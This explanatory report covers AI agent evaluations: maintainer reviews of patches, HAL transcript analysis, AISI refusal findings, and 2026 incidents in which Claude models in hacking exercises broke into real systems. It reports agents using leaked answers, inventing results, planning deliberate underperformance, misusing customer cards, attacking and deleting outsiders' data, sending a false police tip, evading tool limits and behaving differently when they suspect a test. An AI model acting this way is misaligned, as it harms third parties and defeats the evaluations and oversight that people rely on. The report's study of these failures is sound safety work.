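The reasons varied by model, sometimes in ways that the test scores did not show. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. But the maintainers' reviews showed that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

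It is less clear whether the gap is growing, and five models are too few to support a forecast. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

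METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. If so, those problems reflect the models' propensities more than their capabilities. The reviews were also artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks. METR did tell the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

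The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests, but OpenAI's audit of those tests gives some reason to doubt this. METR checked the assumption by having maintainers review 31 failing patches on 27 tasks, and found valid work on only one task. This result supports the assumption, but with so few tasks, the true share of tasks with valid work among the failing patches could be nearly one in five.

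METR points out that this gap makes the 2025 slowdown a little less surprising. At the time, leading models could solve 40 to 52 percent of Verified's tasks on their own, as scored by the benchmark. A programmer who must bring a passing patch up to the project's standards saves less time than one might expect from such a score.

### What happened to AI-written code afterward

The newest model in METR's review came out in September 2025, and the evidence on later models is less direct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. All six fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability. This supports METR's wider point that a high score doesn't mean a model's work is usable, but it doesn't show how large the gap between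 scores and usable work now is on coding tasks.

Agents' high acceptance rates in real projects do not necessarily contradict METR's findings. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines changes to the code that sets up servers and networks. Projects accepted 87.4 percent of the changes from "silent" agents, which did not disclose their role, and 78.9 percent of the changes from humans. But some projects accept changes more readily than others, and among similar changes within the same project, the silent agents' rate was 4 points lower than the humans'. People can also discard or repair an agent's work before submitting it, whereas METR's maintainers saw what the model had produced in one attempt.

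Reviewers may be harder on AI work when they know its source. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which people rated how willing they were to accept code changes that had passed automated tests. For changes that reorganize code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI's work than a human's, and 21 were more willing. This bias is unlikely to explain METR's result unless the maintainers could guess the source from the style.

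Acceptance also doesn't prove that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 accepted changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, and 9 made no significant difference to performance or worsened it. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the change worked.

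Companies seem to spend more time on review because of this gap. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed records from 718 firms and found that coding agents raised programmers' productivity, but that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. As a result, the gains did not fully carry over into software output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study with a similar result, in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release as much new software.

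These findings are a reason for caution about estimates based on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality and concision is weak, because developers in the 2025 trial took longer with AI even though they wrote more code per hour of expected work.

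METR has since examined Anthropic's progress from inside the company. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, where a score is most likely to overstate usefulness. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have little chance to check the estimate.

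### The price of a better answer

The 2025 trial paid programmers $150 an hour, for a total of about $74,000, or $300 per task. MarginLab's daily test of Claude Code would cost $2 to $3 per task at Anthropic's usage-based prices. The trial was precise enough to refute a belief that was wrong by about 40 percentage points, but it had almost no chance of detecting a 5 percent slowdown caused by a new version of a tool. Judging by the spread of the trial's results, detecting such a slowdown reliably would take about 5,000 tasks and $1.5 million in pay.

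A test suite is therefore the sensible way to compare versions of a tool, but finding out whether the tool saves time takes a trial. To learn how many of the tool's passing patches are fit to use, a company could copy METR's review on a small scale. Its senior programmers would judge a random sample of those patches, mixed with human patches the company had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They would have to repeat the review when the model changes, because two models with almost the same score, like GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, can leave them with different amounts of work.

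## What the records of 21,730 agent runs showed that scores did not

METR's maintainers judged finished patches, which shows whether an agent's work is usable but not how the agent produced it. Learning that requires reading the transcripts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected 21,730 transcripts by running 9 models on 9 benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The project, led from Princeton University and known as HAL, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 a run, compared with $300 a task in METR's 2025 trial. The researchers had a language model search some of the transcripts for behavior that the scores couldn't show.

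### One harness, several scaffolds

Before HAL, people had little basis for comparing these models as agents. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the models with the same scaffold. HAL runs every agent through one evaluation harness, which also tracks cost. It can use hundreds of machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours.

A common harness also gives testers one place to fix errors that distort scores. For example, if an agent exceeds a provider's limit on requests and doesn't report the error, the grader counts a wrong answer that the model never gave. But a harness can't stop providers from updating a model without changing its name, as one company did with DeepSeek R1 on the day the newer version came out.

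HAL held the harness constant, so it could compare the same model's results under different scaffolds. The table gives some of those results, with the cost of running the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model | One scaffold | Another scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites) | GPT-5 | SeeAct: 42.3%, $171 | Browser-Use: 32.0%, $736 |
| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4 | SeeAct: 36.7%, $246 | Browser-Use: 40.0%, $1,577 |
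| CORE-Bench Hard (45 papers to reproduce) | Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Agent: 51.1%, $412 | Generalist: 35.6%, $375 |
| GAIA (165 research questions) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | Open Deep Research: 35.8%, $114 | Generalist: 64.2%, $122 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks) | GPT-5 | SWE-Agent: 46.0%, $163 | Generalist: 12.0%, $58 |

The first two rows show that the ranking of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 depends on the scaffold. GPT-5 wins by 5.6 points with SeeAct, which works from screenshots, but loses by 8 with Browser-Use, which controls the browser through software. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this 13.6-point swing, because the margin of error is about 11 points even if we ignore the gain from pairing the tasks. All four Claude configurations did better with Browser-Use, and all the OpenAI ones except GPT-4.1 did better with SeeAct. Someone who tested both companies' models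 with only one of these scaffolds would have favored one company without knowing it.

The Browser-Use scaffold costs about four times as much as SeeAct with GPT-5 and six times as much with Sonnet 4. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the scaffold's effect on cost with a ninefold difference, but that figure compares GPT-5 on SeeAct with Sonnet 4 on Browser-Use, so it also includes the effect of changing the model.

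HAL's "generalist" scaffold, which has the same basic tools on every benchmark, usually did worse than scaffolds built for a particular benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, it did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. The costs for that benchmark are less reliable than the scores, because HAL charged SWE-Agent, the specialized scaffold, full price for text that the provider had cached. On GAIA, the generalist scaffold did better for six of the nine model configurations that HAL ran with both scaffolds. A specialized scaffold therefore doesn't guarantee a higher score, and testers have to try several scaffolds to find out the most a model can do.

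### Effort and price

The HAL paper compared a model at high reasoning effort with the same model at low effort, or with no reasoning, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of them. By the scores in the paper's tables, it fell in 17, stayed the same in 4 and rose in 15, with an average gain of less than half a point. These results are less striking than the paper's summary, which describes higher reasoning effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs".

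A few of the changes were large. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 30.9 to 58 percent on 307 competitive programming problems, far more than chance could explain. Claude Opus 4.1 had the biggest fall, from 54 to 32 percent on 50 airline tasks. Most HAL evaluations were run only once because of cost, and chance could easily produce one fall of that size among 36 comparisons.

"High effort" also means different things for different models. For Anthropic's models it allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning, while OpenAI doesn't disclose its limits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, set several models to high effort and found in the transcripts that two of them hardly reasoned. HAL's result is a good reason to test an effort setting before paying for it, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

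Price was a poor guide to accuracy too. The most expensive run outscored every cheaper model or mixture of models on only one of the nine benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches, OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8 percent for $15, while Claude Opus 4.1 scored 7.3 percent for $385.

The transcripts explain part of that gap. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents not to guess, and Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but declined to answer because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. The benchmark's instructions also told agents to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, while the scaffold's instructions told them to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some agents followed the scaffold and explained what was missing, and the grader treated the explanation as a wrong answer. In both cases, the score understated the agent's ability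 to search.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

HAL's researchers couldn't read all the transcripts, so they used Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that has a language model flag transcripts matching a written question. They started with simple questions, such as whether the agent had double-checked its answer, and used the results to write stricter rules. On AssistantBench, the final rule counted an answer as double-checked only if the agent had consulted a second, independent source before answering. GPT-5 applied the rules to 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, and people then read a sample of those it flagged.

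Two measures describe how well such a search works:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all transcripts that deserved a flag

HAL reports only precision. To measure recall, people would also have had to read transcripts that GPT-5 had not flagged to find what it had missed, which takes much longer.

| Benchmark | What GPT-5 looked for | Flags that people checked | Precision |
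|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Broken instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Agents checking their results | 31 | 100% |
| τ-bench Airline | Broken instructions | 36 | 94% |

These are good results, but the samples are small. Even with all 31 flags correct, the true share of false flags could be as high as 9 percent. On the AssistantBench question, Claude Sonnet 4 largely agreed with GPT-5 (κ = 0.82). None of the three samples covered the question about cheating, so the paper gives no error rate for its most serious findings, though it does print examples that readers can judge.

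Using the flags to explain why agents succeed is harder. The conference version of *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after adjusting for differences between models, benchmarks and tasks, the odds of success were 1.87 times as high when an agent checked its work. Kirgis's slides, *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (2025), describe such agents as nearly twice as likely to succeed. But odds are not probabilities. If an agent has a 50 percent chance of success, multiplying its odds by 1.87 raises that chance to 65 percent, not to nearly 100. An agent also needs a candidate answer before it can check one, so part of the difference may come from having found an answer at all.

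### Looked-up answers, invented values and the wrong credit card

In one AssistantBench task, the agent must find the eatery still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays that is closest to a Connecticut state park. While searching the web, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the benchmark's questions and answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. It noted that the page seemed to be a benchmark for testing AI systems, took the answer, McDonald's, from the page, and began another search to confirm it.

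An agent that uses such an answer gets a score that is too high. In the paper's two other examples, however, the agent did not use what it had found. HAL reports eight cases, in roughly 400 AssistantBench runs, in which an agent found an answer on Hugging Face or in a research paper. Even if all eight agents succeeded only because of this, the average score would have risen by just 2 points. The effect on one model's score could be larger, because HAL used 33 of the benchmark's tasks, so each was worth 3 points.

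Some agents made up results. When DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a paper's script to run on a CORE-Bench task, it edited the file and entered values with no basis in the data. In another case, o4-mini couldn't run a simulation, so it guessed which of two methods used more energy from its general knowledge of such methods.

An invented result inflates the score only if the grader accepts it. An arbitrary decimal number will rarely match the paper's, but a guess between two methods has an even chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the score is accurate but doesn't show that the agent presented an invented result as real. CORE-Bench gives a zero both to that agent and to one that admits the script won't run, though a scientist would much rather have the one that admits it.

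The same problem is more serious in the airline tasks of τ-bench. One simulated customer had a budget of $1,000, and Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. In another run it bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the purchase. GPT-5 also charged the wrong payment method. A wrong charge should fail the benchmark's check of the database, so these errors shouldn't inflate the score. But the score doesn't measure the harm, because an agent that books nothing gets the same zero as one that spends twice the customer's budget.

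An agent can also take a harmful action and still receive a passing score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a study by Levy and colleagues of web agents that managed code repositories and online shops under a written safety policy. The agents violated the policy in nearly 40 percent of the tasks they completed. For instance, an agent might skip a required confirmation and still leave the shop's records as the grader expects.

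The customers and credit cards in τ-bench are simulated, unlike some of the systems that agents broke into during tests in 2026. The runs with the wrong cards also used a flawed scaffold from the benchmark's official repository. The scaffold shows the model worked examples, and analysis with Docent showed that some of these came from the test itself. HAL had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold, and it excluded all their scores, which were probably too high. The transcripts still show that agents can misuse a customer's card, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often.

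### Refusals that looked like inability

The UK AI Security Institute found a different problem in 6,390 transcripts from its private hacking exercises, in which an agent breaks into a test system to find a hidden string of text called the "flag". Nine models each attempted all 71 exercises ten times. The institute doesn't name the models or their two developers.

One model, B4, produced transcripts of about 800 messages in roughly 30 percent of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95 percent of its messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered the refusal in the tool for submitting flags, and the scaffold counted it as a wrong guess and prompted the model to continue. Over 710 attempts, B4 used that tool about 60,000 times.

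All of this counts as failure in a pass rate. The Institute concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused. A safety team that relied on the score could have underestimated the model's hacking ability, because those attempts showed only a tendency to refuse. People who remove that tendency with a different prompt or more training might find the ability intact.

Other models began the work but stopped before finishing. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or gave the user instructions. One gave up in a long message that began "My dearest friend". These cases are harder to interpret, because a model may stop when it has no other approach to try or when a better prompt would have kept it going. The Institute didn't test which of these failures would disappear under a different prompt or scaffold.

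A transcript can suggest why an agent failed, but testers have to change the suspected cause and rerun the task to check. Transluce did this in March 2025 with InterCode, another set of hacking exercises. The transcripts showed that agents struggled because the test machines lacked some Python packages. After Transluce installed them, the score rose from 68.6 to 78 percent. HAL didn't attempt such reruns on a large scale. In its transcripts, agents met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, but nobody knows how many of those tasks they would otherwise have completed.

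### Three threats and four guidelines

Kirgis and colleagues sort problems like these into three types. One type, threats to internal validity, makes the score a poor measure of the agent's ability. Leaked answers raise the score, while missing packages, refusals, faulty graders and deliberate underperformance lower it. In one test, o3's visible reasoning included a plan to answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well.

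Other problems threaten external validity, which is how well results hold outside the test. An agent may do well in a test and then get stuck on the pop-ups of ordinary websites. It may also do better outside the test, where it has more time. In one set of simulated cyberattacks, agents kept improving as their token limit rose to 50 million. The AI Security Institute's hacking exercises stopped at 2.5 million tokens, so some of its models might have solved more with a higher limit.

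The last type concerns safety, where an agent does something harmful or dangerous while working toward a result. This is separate from validity, because a score can measure ability perfectly without showing the harm.

The paper's guidelines for reading transcripts follow from these distinctions:

1. Decide which threat to look for, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for agents that delete databases should worry most about missing one, since a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. Someone who wants to know whether a habit improves the score has to control both kinds of error.
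2. Check that the record is complete. Nobody can tell whether an agent cheated without seeing its full instructions.
3. Refine the question on some transcripts, then have people check the answers on others.
4. Compare how often the behavior appears in successful and failed runs. If agents cheat only on tasks that they fail anyway, cheating hasn't raised the score.

Following the last guideline would have made HAL's findings more precise. HAL reports how often agents found an answer online, but not how many of those agents then passed the task.

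### The airline tasks reexamined

Kirgis and colleagues tried the method on the 50 airline tasks of the original τ-bench, using 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, especially those on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then examined the failed runs and judged whether each should have passed, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

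They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer violated the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. In one, the tool for upgrading a customer's cabin changed only the price.

The paper's claim that the benchmark understated ability by nearly 50 percent refers to pass^5, the chance that an agent passes a task five times out of five. If an agent has passed c of n trials on a task, the estimate for that task is

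C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five trials from n. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. Across the 13 models, this score averaged 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40 percent on the 25 sound ones. The original figure is 48 percent lower than the corrected one.

Since each group makes up half the benchmark, the two averages imply that the agents scored 2 × 20.8 − 40, or 1.6 percent, on the faulty tasks. They almost never passed these tasks, so removing them nearly doubled the average. The corrected figure is a better estimate of how consistently the agents handle a sound task, but it would match their score on a repaired benchmark only if the faulty tasks, once fixed, were about as hard as the others.

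The search could also only raise scores, because the written rule limited the models to failed runs. The search therefore couldn't find tasks that agents passed when they should have failed. Yadav found such tasks in the benchmark's successor, where an agent that handed every customer to a human still passed many of them.

Agents with similar scores could still behave differently in use. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer is told to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues had a model count how often the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. The paper gives no error rate for this count, and 13 tasks is a small sample. If the difference is real, an airline would have a strong reason to prefer Gemini, since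 some real customers will make such demands.

### Objections to reading the records

Finding a shortcut is sometimes a useful skill, since a person who wants to know where to eat doesn't care whether the answer comes from a restaurant's website or a data set. But the score is supposed to predict how the agent will do on the user's next question, and the shortcut won't work there. The data set had the answer only because someone had written it for a benchmark, and nobody has done that for the next question.

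Cost is a fairly small obstacle to reading agent records. HAL's records contain about 2.5 billion tokens. Having GPT-5 read all of them once would have cost about $3,100 at its price at the time, or 8 percent of what it cost to produce them. Refining the questions takes extra readings, but only of a sample, and people have to check what the model flags. The AI Security Institute found B4's refusals even more simply, by counting messages and searching for phrases.

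The model that reads the transcripts also makes mistakes. The table compares the judgments of two models and an earlier Amazon audit with the 25 faulty airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues identified.

| Who judged the 50 tasks | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
| Amazon's researchers | 24 | 83% | 80% |

GPT-5 missed only two faulty tasks but flagged 12 sound ones. Deleting every task it flagged would have discarded nearly half of the sound tasks. Using it as a first filter would have let the researchers read 35 tasks instead of 50. Its recall may look better than it was, because the researchers saw the models' flags before making their own decisions. Human judgment is an imperfect standard too, as the two human audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, for a κ of only 0.64.

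Even a perfect reader is limited by what the record contains. B5, the newest model from one of the developers in the Institute's study, wrote no comment in more than three quarters of its messages, so anyone reading its transcripts has to infer the agent's purpose mostly from its actions.

Transcripts from real customers raise serious privacy concerns, which were one reason Anthropic's engineers were slow to find the faults of 2025. Benchmark transcripts rarely raise these concerns, but they can expose trade secrets, such as a company's system prompt. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. The Institute went further and withheld the names of the models. This protects the developers, but it prevents people choosing a model from learning which one refused about a third of its tasks.

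Published transcripts can also contaminate a benchmark, since the record of a successful run usually contains the solution. An agent may find it during a search, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet found AssistantBench's data. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the questions used to review the transcripts, the number of flags and their error rates, and to let outside auditors read the full records. There is much less reason to withhold transcripts when a benchmark's answers are already public.

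## Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Each model had to find a hidden "flag" on a fictional company's network, in a hacking exercise like those the UK AI Security Institute uses. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online.

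The incidents involved seven runs and four models. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copying user data and deleting records. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered systems unrelated to their exercises.

### What the exercises measured and what the transcripts recorded

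Anthropic runs these exercises to measure how well a model can hack, so that it can choose suitable safeguards before a release. The models therefore run without the filters that protect released versions. A model succeeds by finding the flag. Mythos 5 ran out of time, the early Opus 4.6 used up its token budget, Opus 4.7 lost access to the company's system, and the research model stopped its attack. Probably none of them had found the flag by then, in which case a pass rate would show only that they failed.

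The transcripts show that Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" if this was the real internet. It then concluded again that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). When outside systems began installing the software, it assumed they were a scripted part of the exercise.

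### How long the records went unread

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own transcripts on July 23, and the next day it found its first three incidents among 141,006 runs. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the incidents.

That search missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR. They contained the fourth incident, which happened in January.

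| Event | When it happened | When it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 enters an outside system | January | August | About seven months |
| Earliest of the first three incidents | April | July 24 | About three months |
| False tip to the police | July 18 | Police told on October 7 | 81 days |

The false tip came from a different kind of test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form claiming to remember someone "matching the description", though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits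 a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude got around a fee or a limit on one of its tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four break-ins and says they had minimal impact. In most of them, though, Claude showed a milder form of the same habit by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

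The evidence of the break-ins was in Anthropic's stored transcripts but went unnoticed until someone looked, and finding the first three then took a day. Anthropic has too many transcripts for any staff to read them all. After discovering the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million of them. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

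This is reassuring, but four known cases are a weak test of a search. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. The known cases may also be easier to find than others, because earlier searches had already found them. And a scan for internet access can't detect harm that a model does inside a closed system.

Reading the transcripts sooner would have helped most with the long runs. The seven runs each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, which was enough time for someone to step in. Anthropic has since added monitors that stop a run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. After the police tip, it also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works.

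### From a configuration error to misalignment

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models behave in ways their developers don't intend. The models had been misinformed, and such exercises normally use realistic-looking targets. In September, Anthropic instead attributed the behavior to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

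Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action it had taken during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly reached that conclusion for only 1 percent of its actions. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Even a careful reasoner would have found the same results less convincing after reading that statement.

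A second experiment reflects worse on Mythos 5. The researchers replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan and added evidence that the network was real. In 88 percent of these replays, the model's reasoning mentioned that the target might be real, compared with 11 percent without the evidence. The model still acted outside the exercise about as often, in roughly 45 percent of replays. If a mistaken belief had been driving its actions, weakening that belief should have changed them. Only an explicit statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route.

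Opus 4.7, by contrast, described the company as real in its reasoning but assumed that the exercise included it. In replays, the model acted against the company's system about 69 percent of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and a direct instruction to stay away cut it to zero. Anthropic's original instructions had not clearly stated which systems were off limits, and doing so might have prevented this model's attack.

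A separate case makes it harder to blame every incident on a configuration error. In August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The rate was 21 percent, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent. The rate in Anthropic's first search was far lower, at 6 of 141,006 runs, but few of the runs searched may have combined a live internet connection with a flag that the model couldn't reach.

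The new assessment also weakened the case for the cautious optimism Anthropic had expressed in July, which rested on a single trial. In that trial, the research model, the newest of the three in the first disclosure, was the only one to stop once it recognized that its target was real. When researchers replayed the moment at which it had stopped, it did so again in only about 5.5 percent of attempts.

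### Why the release tests gave no warning

Anthropic's tests before release had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. They had, however, detected a slight difference between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic trained one version with extra exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, partly because it asked fewer unnecessary questions, and the company released it.

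Anthropic now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The decision to leave them out resembles OpenAI's decision about GPT-4o in 2025, because in both cases people liked a version whose fault the tests could not clearly show. A difference within the usual variation is a reason to run more trials, particularly when the possible fault is dangerous.

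### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the incidents to its release tests. In one, the only way to get the flag is to break the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent.

In every harmful run, the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake in its reasoning. This is the main difficulty with using tests to predict behavior, because a model that thinks it is being tested may act differently than it would with real systems. Opus 5, for example, might have behaved perfectly on a real network. However, a model's statement that nothing is at stake is a poor reason to dismiss the harm it does in a test, since Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated when they were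 real.

Two experiments in November 2026 measured how much such suspicions matter, and they gave different answers.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. The evaluations covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six models behaved worse in the evaluations than in real use, and the gap was largest for models that most often misidentified what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true objective raised its success rate substantially, and giving it a false objective lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's commentary, reports a swing of as much as 74 points.

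The other experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), used a programming environment that tempts a model to cheat. When the instructions began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one environment. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so its low rates in obvious traps may not carry over to normal work.

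The sentence in peralice's test revealed both that there was a test and that behavior was being measured. This may partly explain why the result differed from OpenAI's. Mythos 5's conduct would also fit this explanation if the model treated the exercise as a test of whether it could get the flag by any means.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far suspicion could distort a score. Suppose an audit finds bad behavior in a share f of transcripts, and the model suspects a test in a share w. If it always behaves well when suspicious, all the bad behavior comes from the other transcripts, where the rate is

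f/(1 − w)

If an audit finds bad behavior in 2 percent of transcripts, the rate without suspicion could be as high as 3.5 percent when w is 43 percent, Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5.2, and as high as 40 percent when w is 95 percent. These limits assume that Anthropic's tools detect every suspicion and that the model is equally suspicious of mild and extreme scenarios, which is doubtful. If suspicion makes a model behave worse, as in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the rate in real use could be lower than the audit's. Testers can't correct for suspicion without knowing whether it raises or lowers the score.

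### Realistic tests and ordinary use

One response is to make tests harder to recognize. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. In Anthropic's simulations, a model writes the messages that supposedly come from people, and another model may notice this.

The real internet is the most realistic setting for these tests, but the incidents show that tests run there can reach outside systems. AISI had given its agents internet access because real attackers have it. It then paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with monitoring during tests and tighter controls on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes protect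 outsiders, but a restricted network may also be easier for a model to recognize as a test.

Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulated settings has biased its models toward assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. More convincing simulations could strengthen that bias. It would be safer to have models that don't treat a simulation as permission to do harm, because then a wrong guess about their surroundings would matter much less.

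The other response is to compare tests with ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring of training and internal use, and audits that look for misbehavior. OpenAI has also begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. Tracking that gap is the better check on whether a test score carries over to ordinary use, because it measures the difference directly.

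Reviewing ordinary use works best for common decisions. If a model does something reckless in one session out of 10,000, a company must review about 30,000 sessions for a 95 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and by then the model may have harmed someone. Customers' work also rarely includes anything close to a hacking exercise with an unreachable flag. Ordinary use can show that a test misrepresents a model's everyday behavior, but developers still need simulations for rare and dangerous cases.

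### Records with less visible reasoning

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people oversee models are weakening, including how much of the models' reasoning is visible. When less reasoning is visible, someone reading a transcript may still see clearly what an agent did but will find it harder to learn why.

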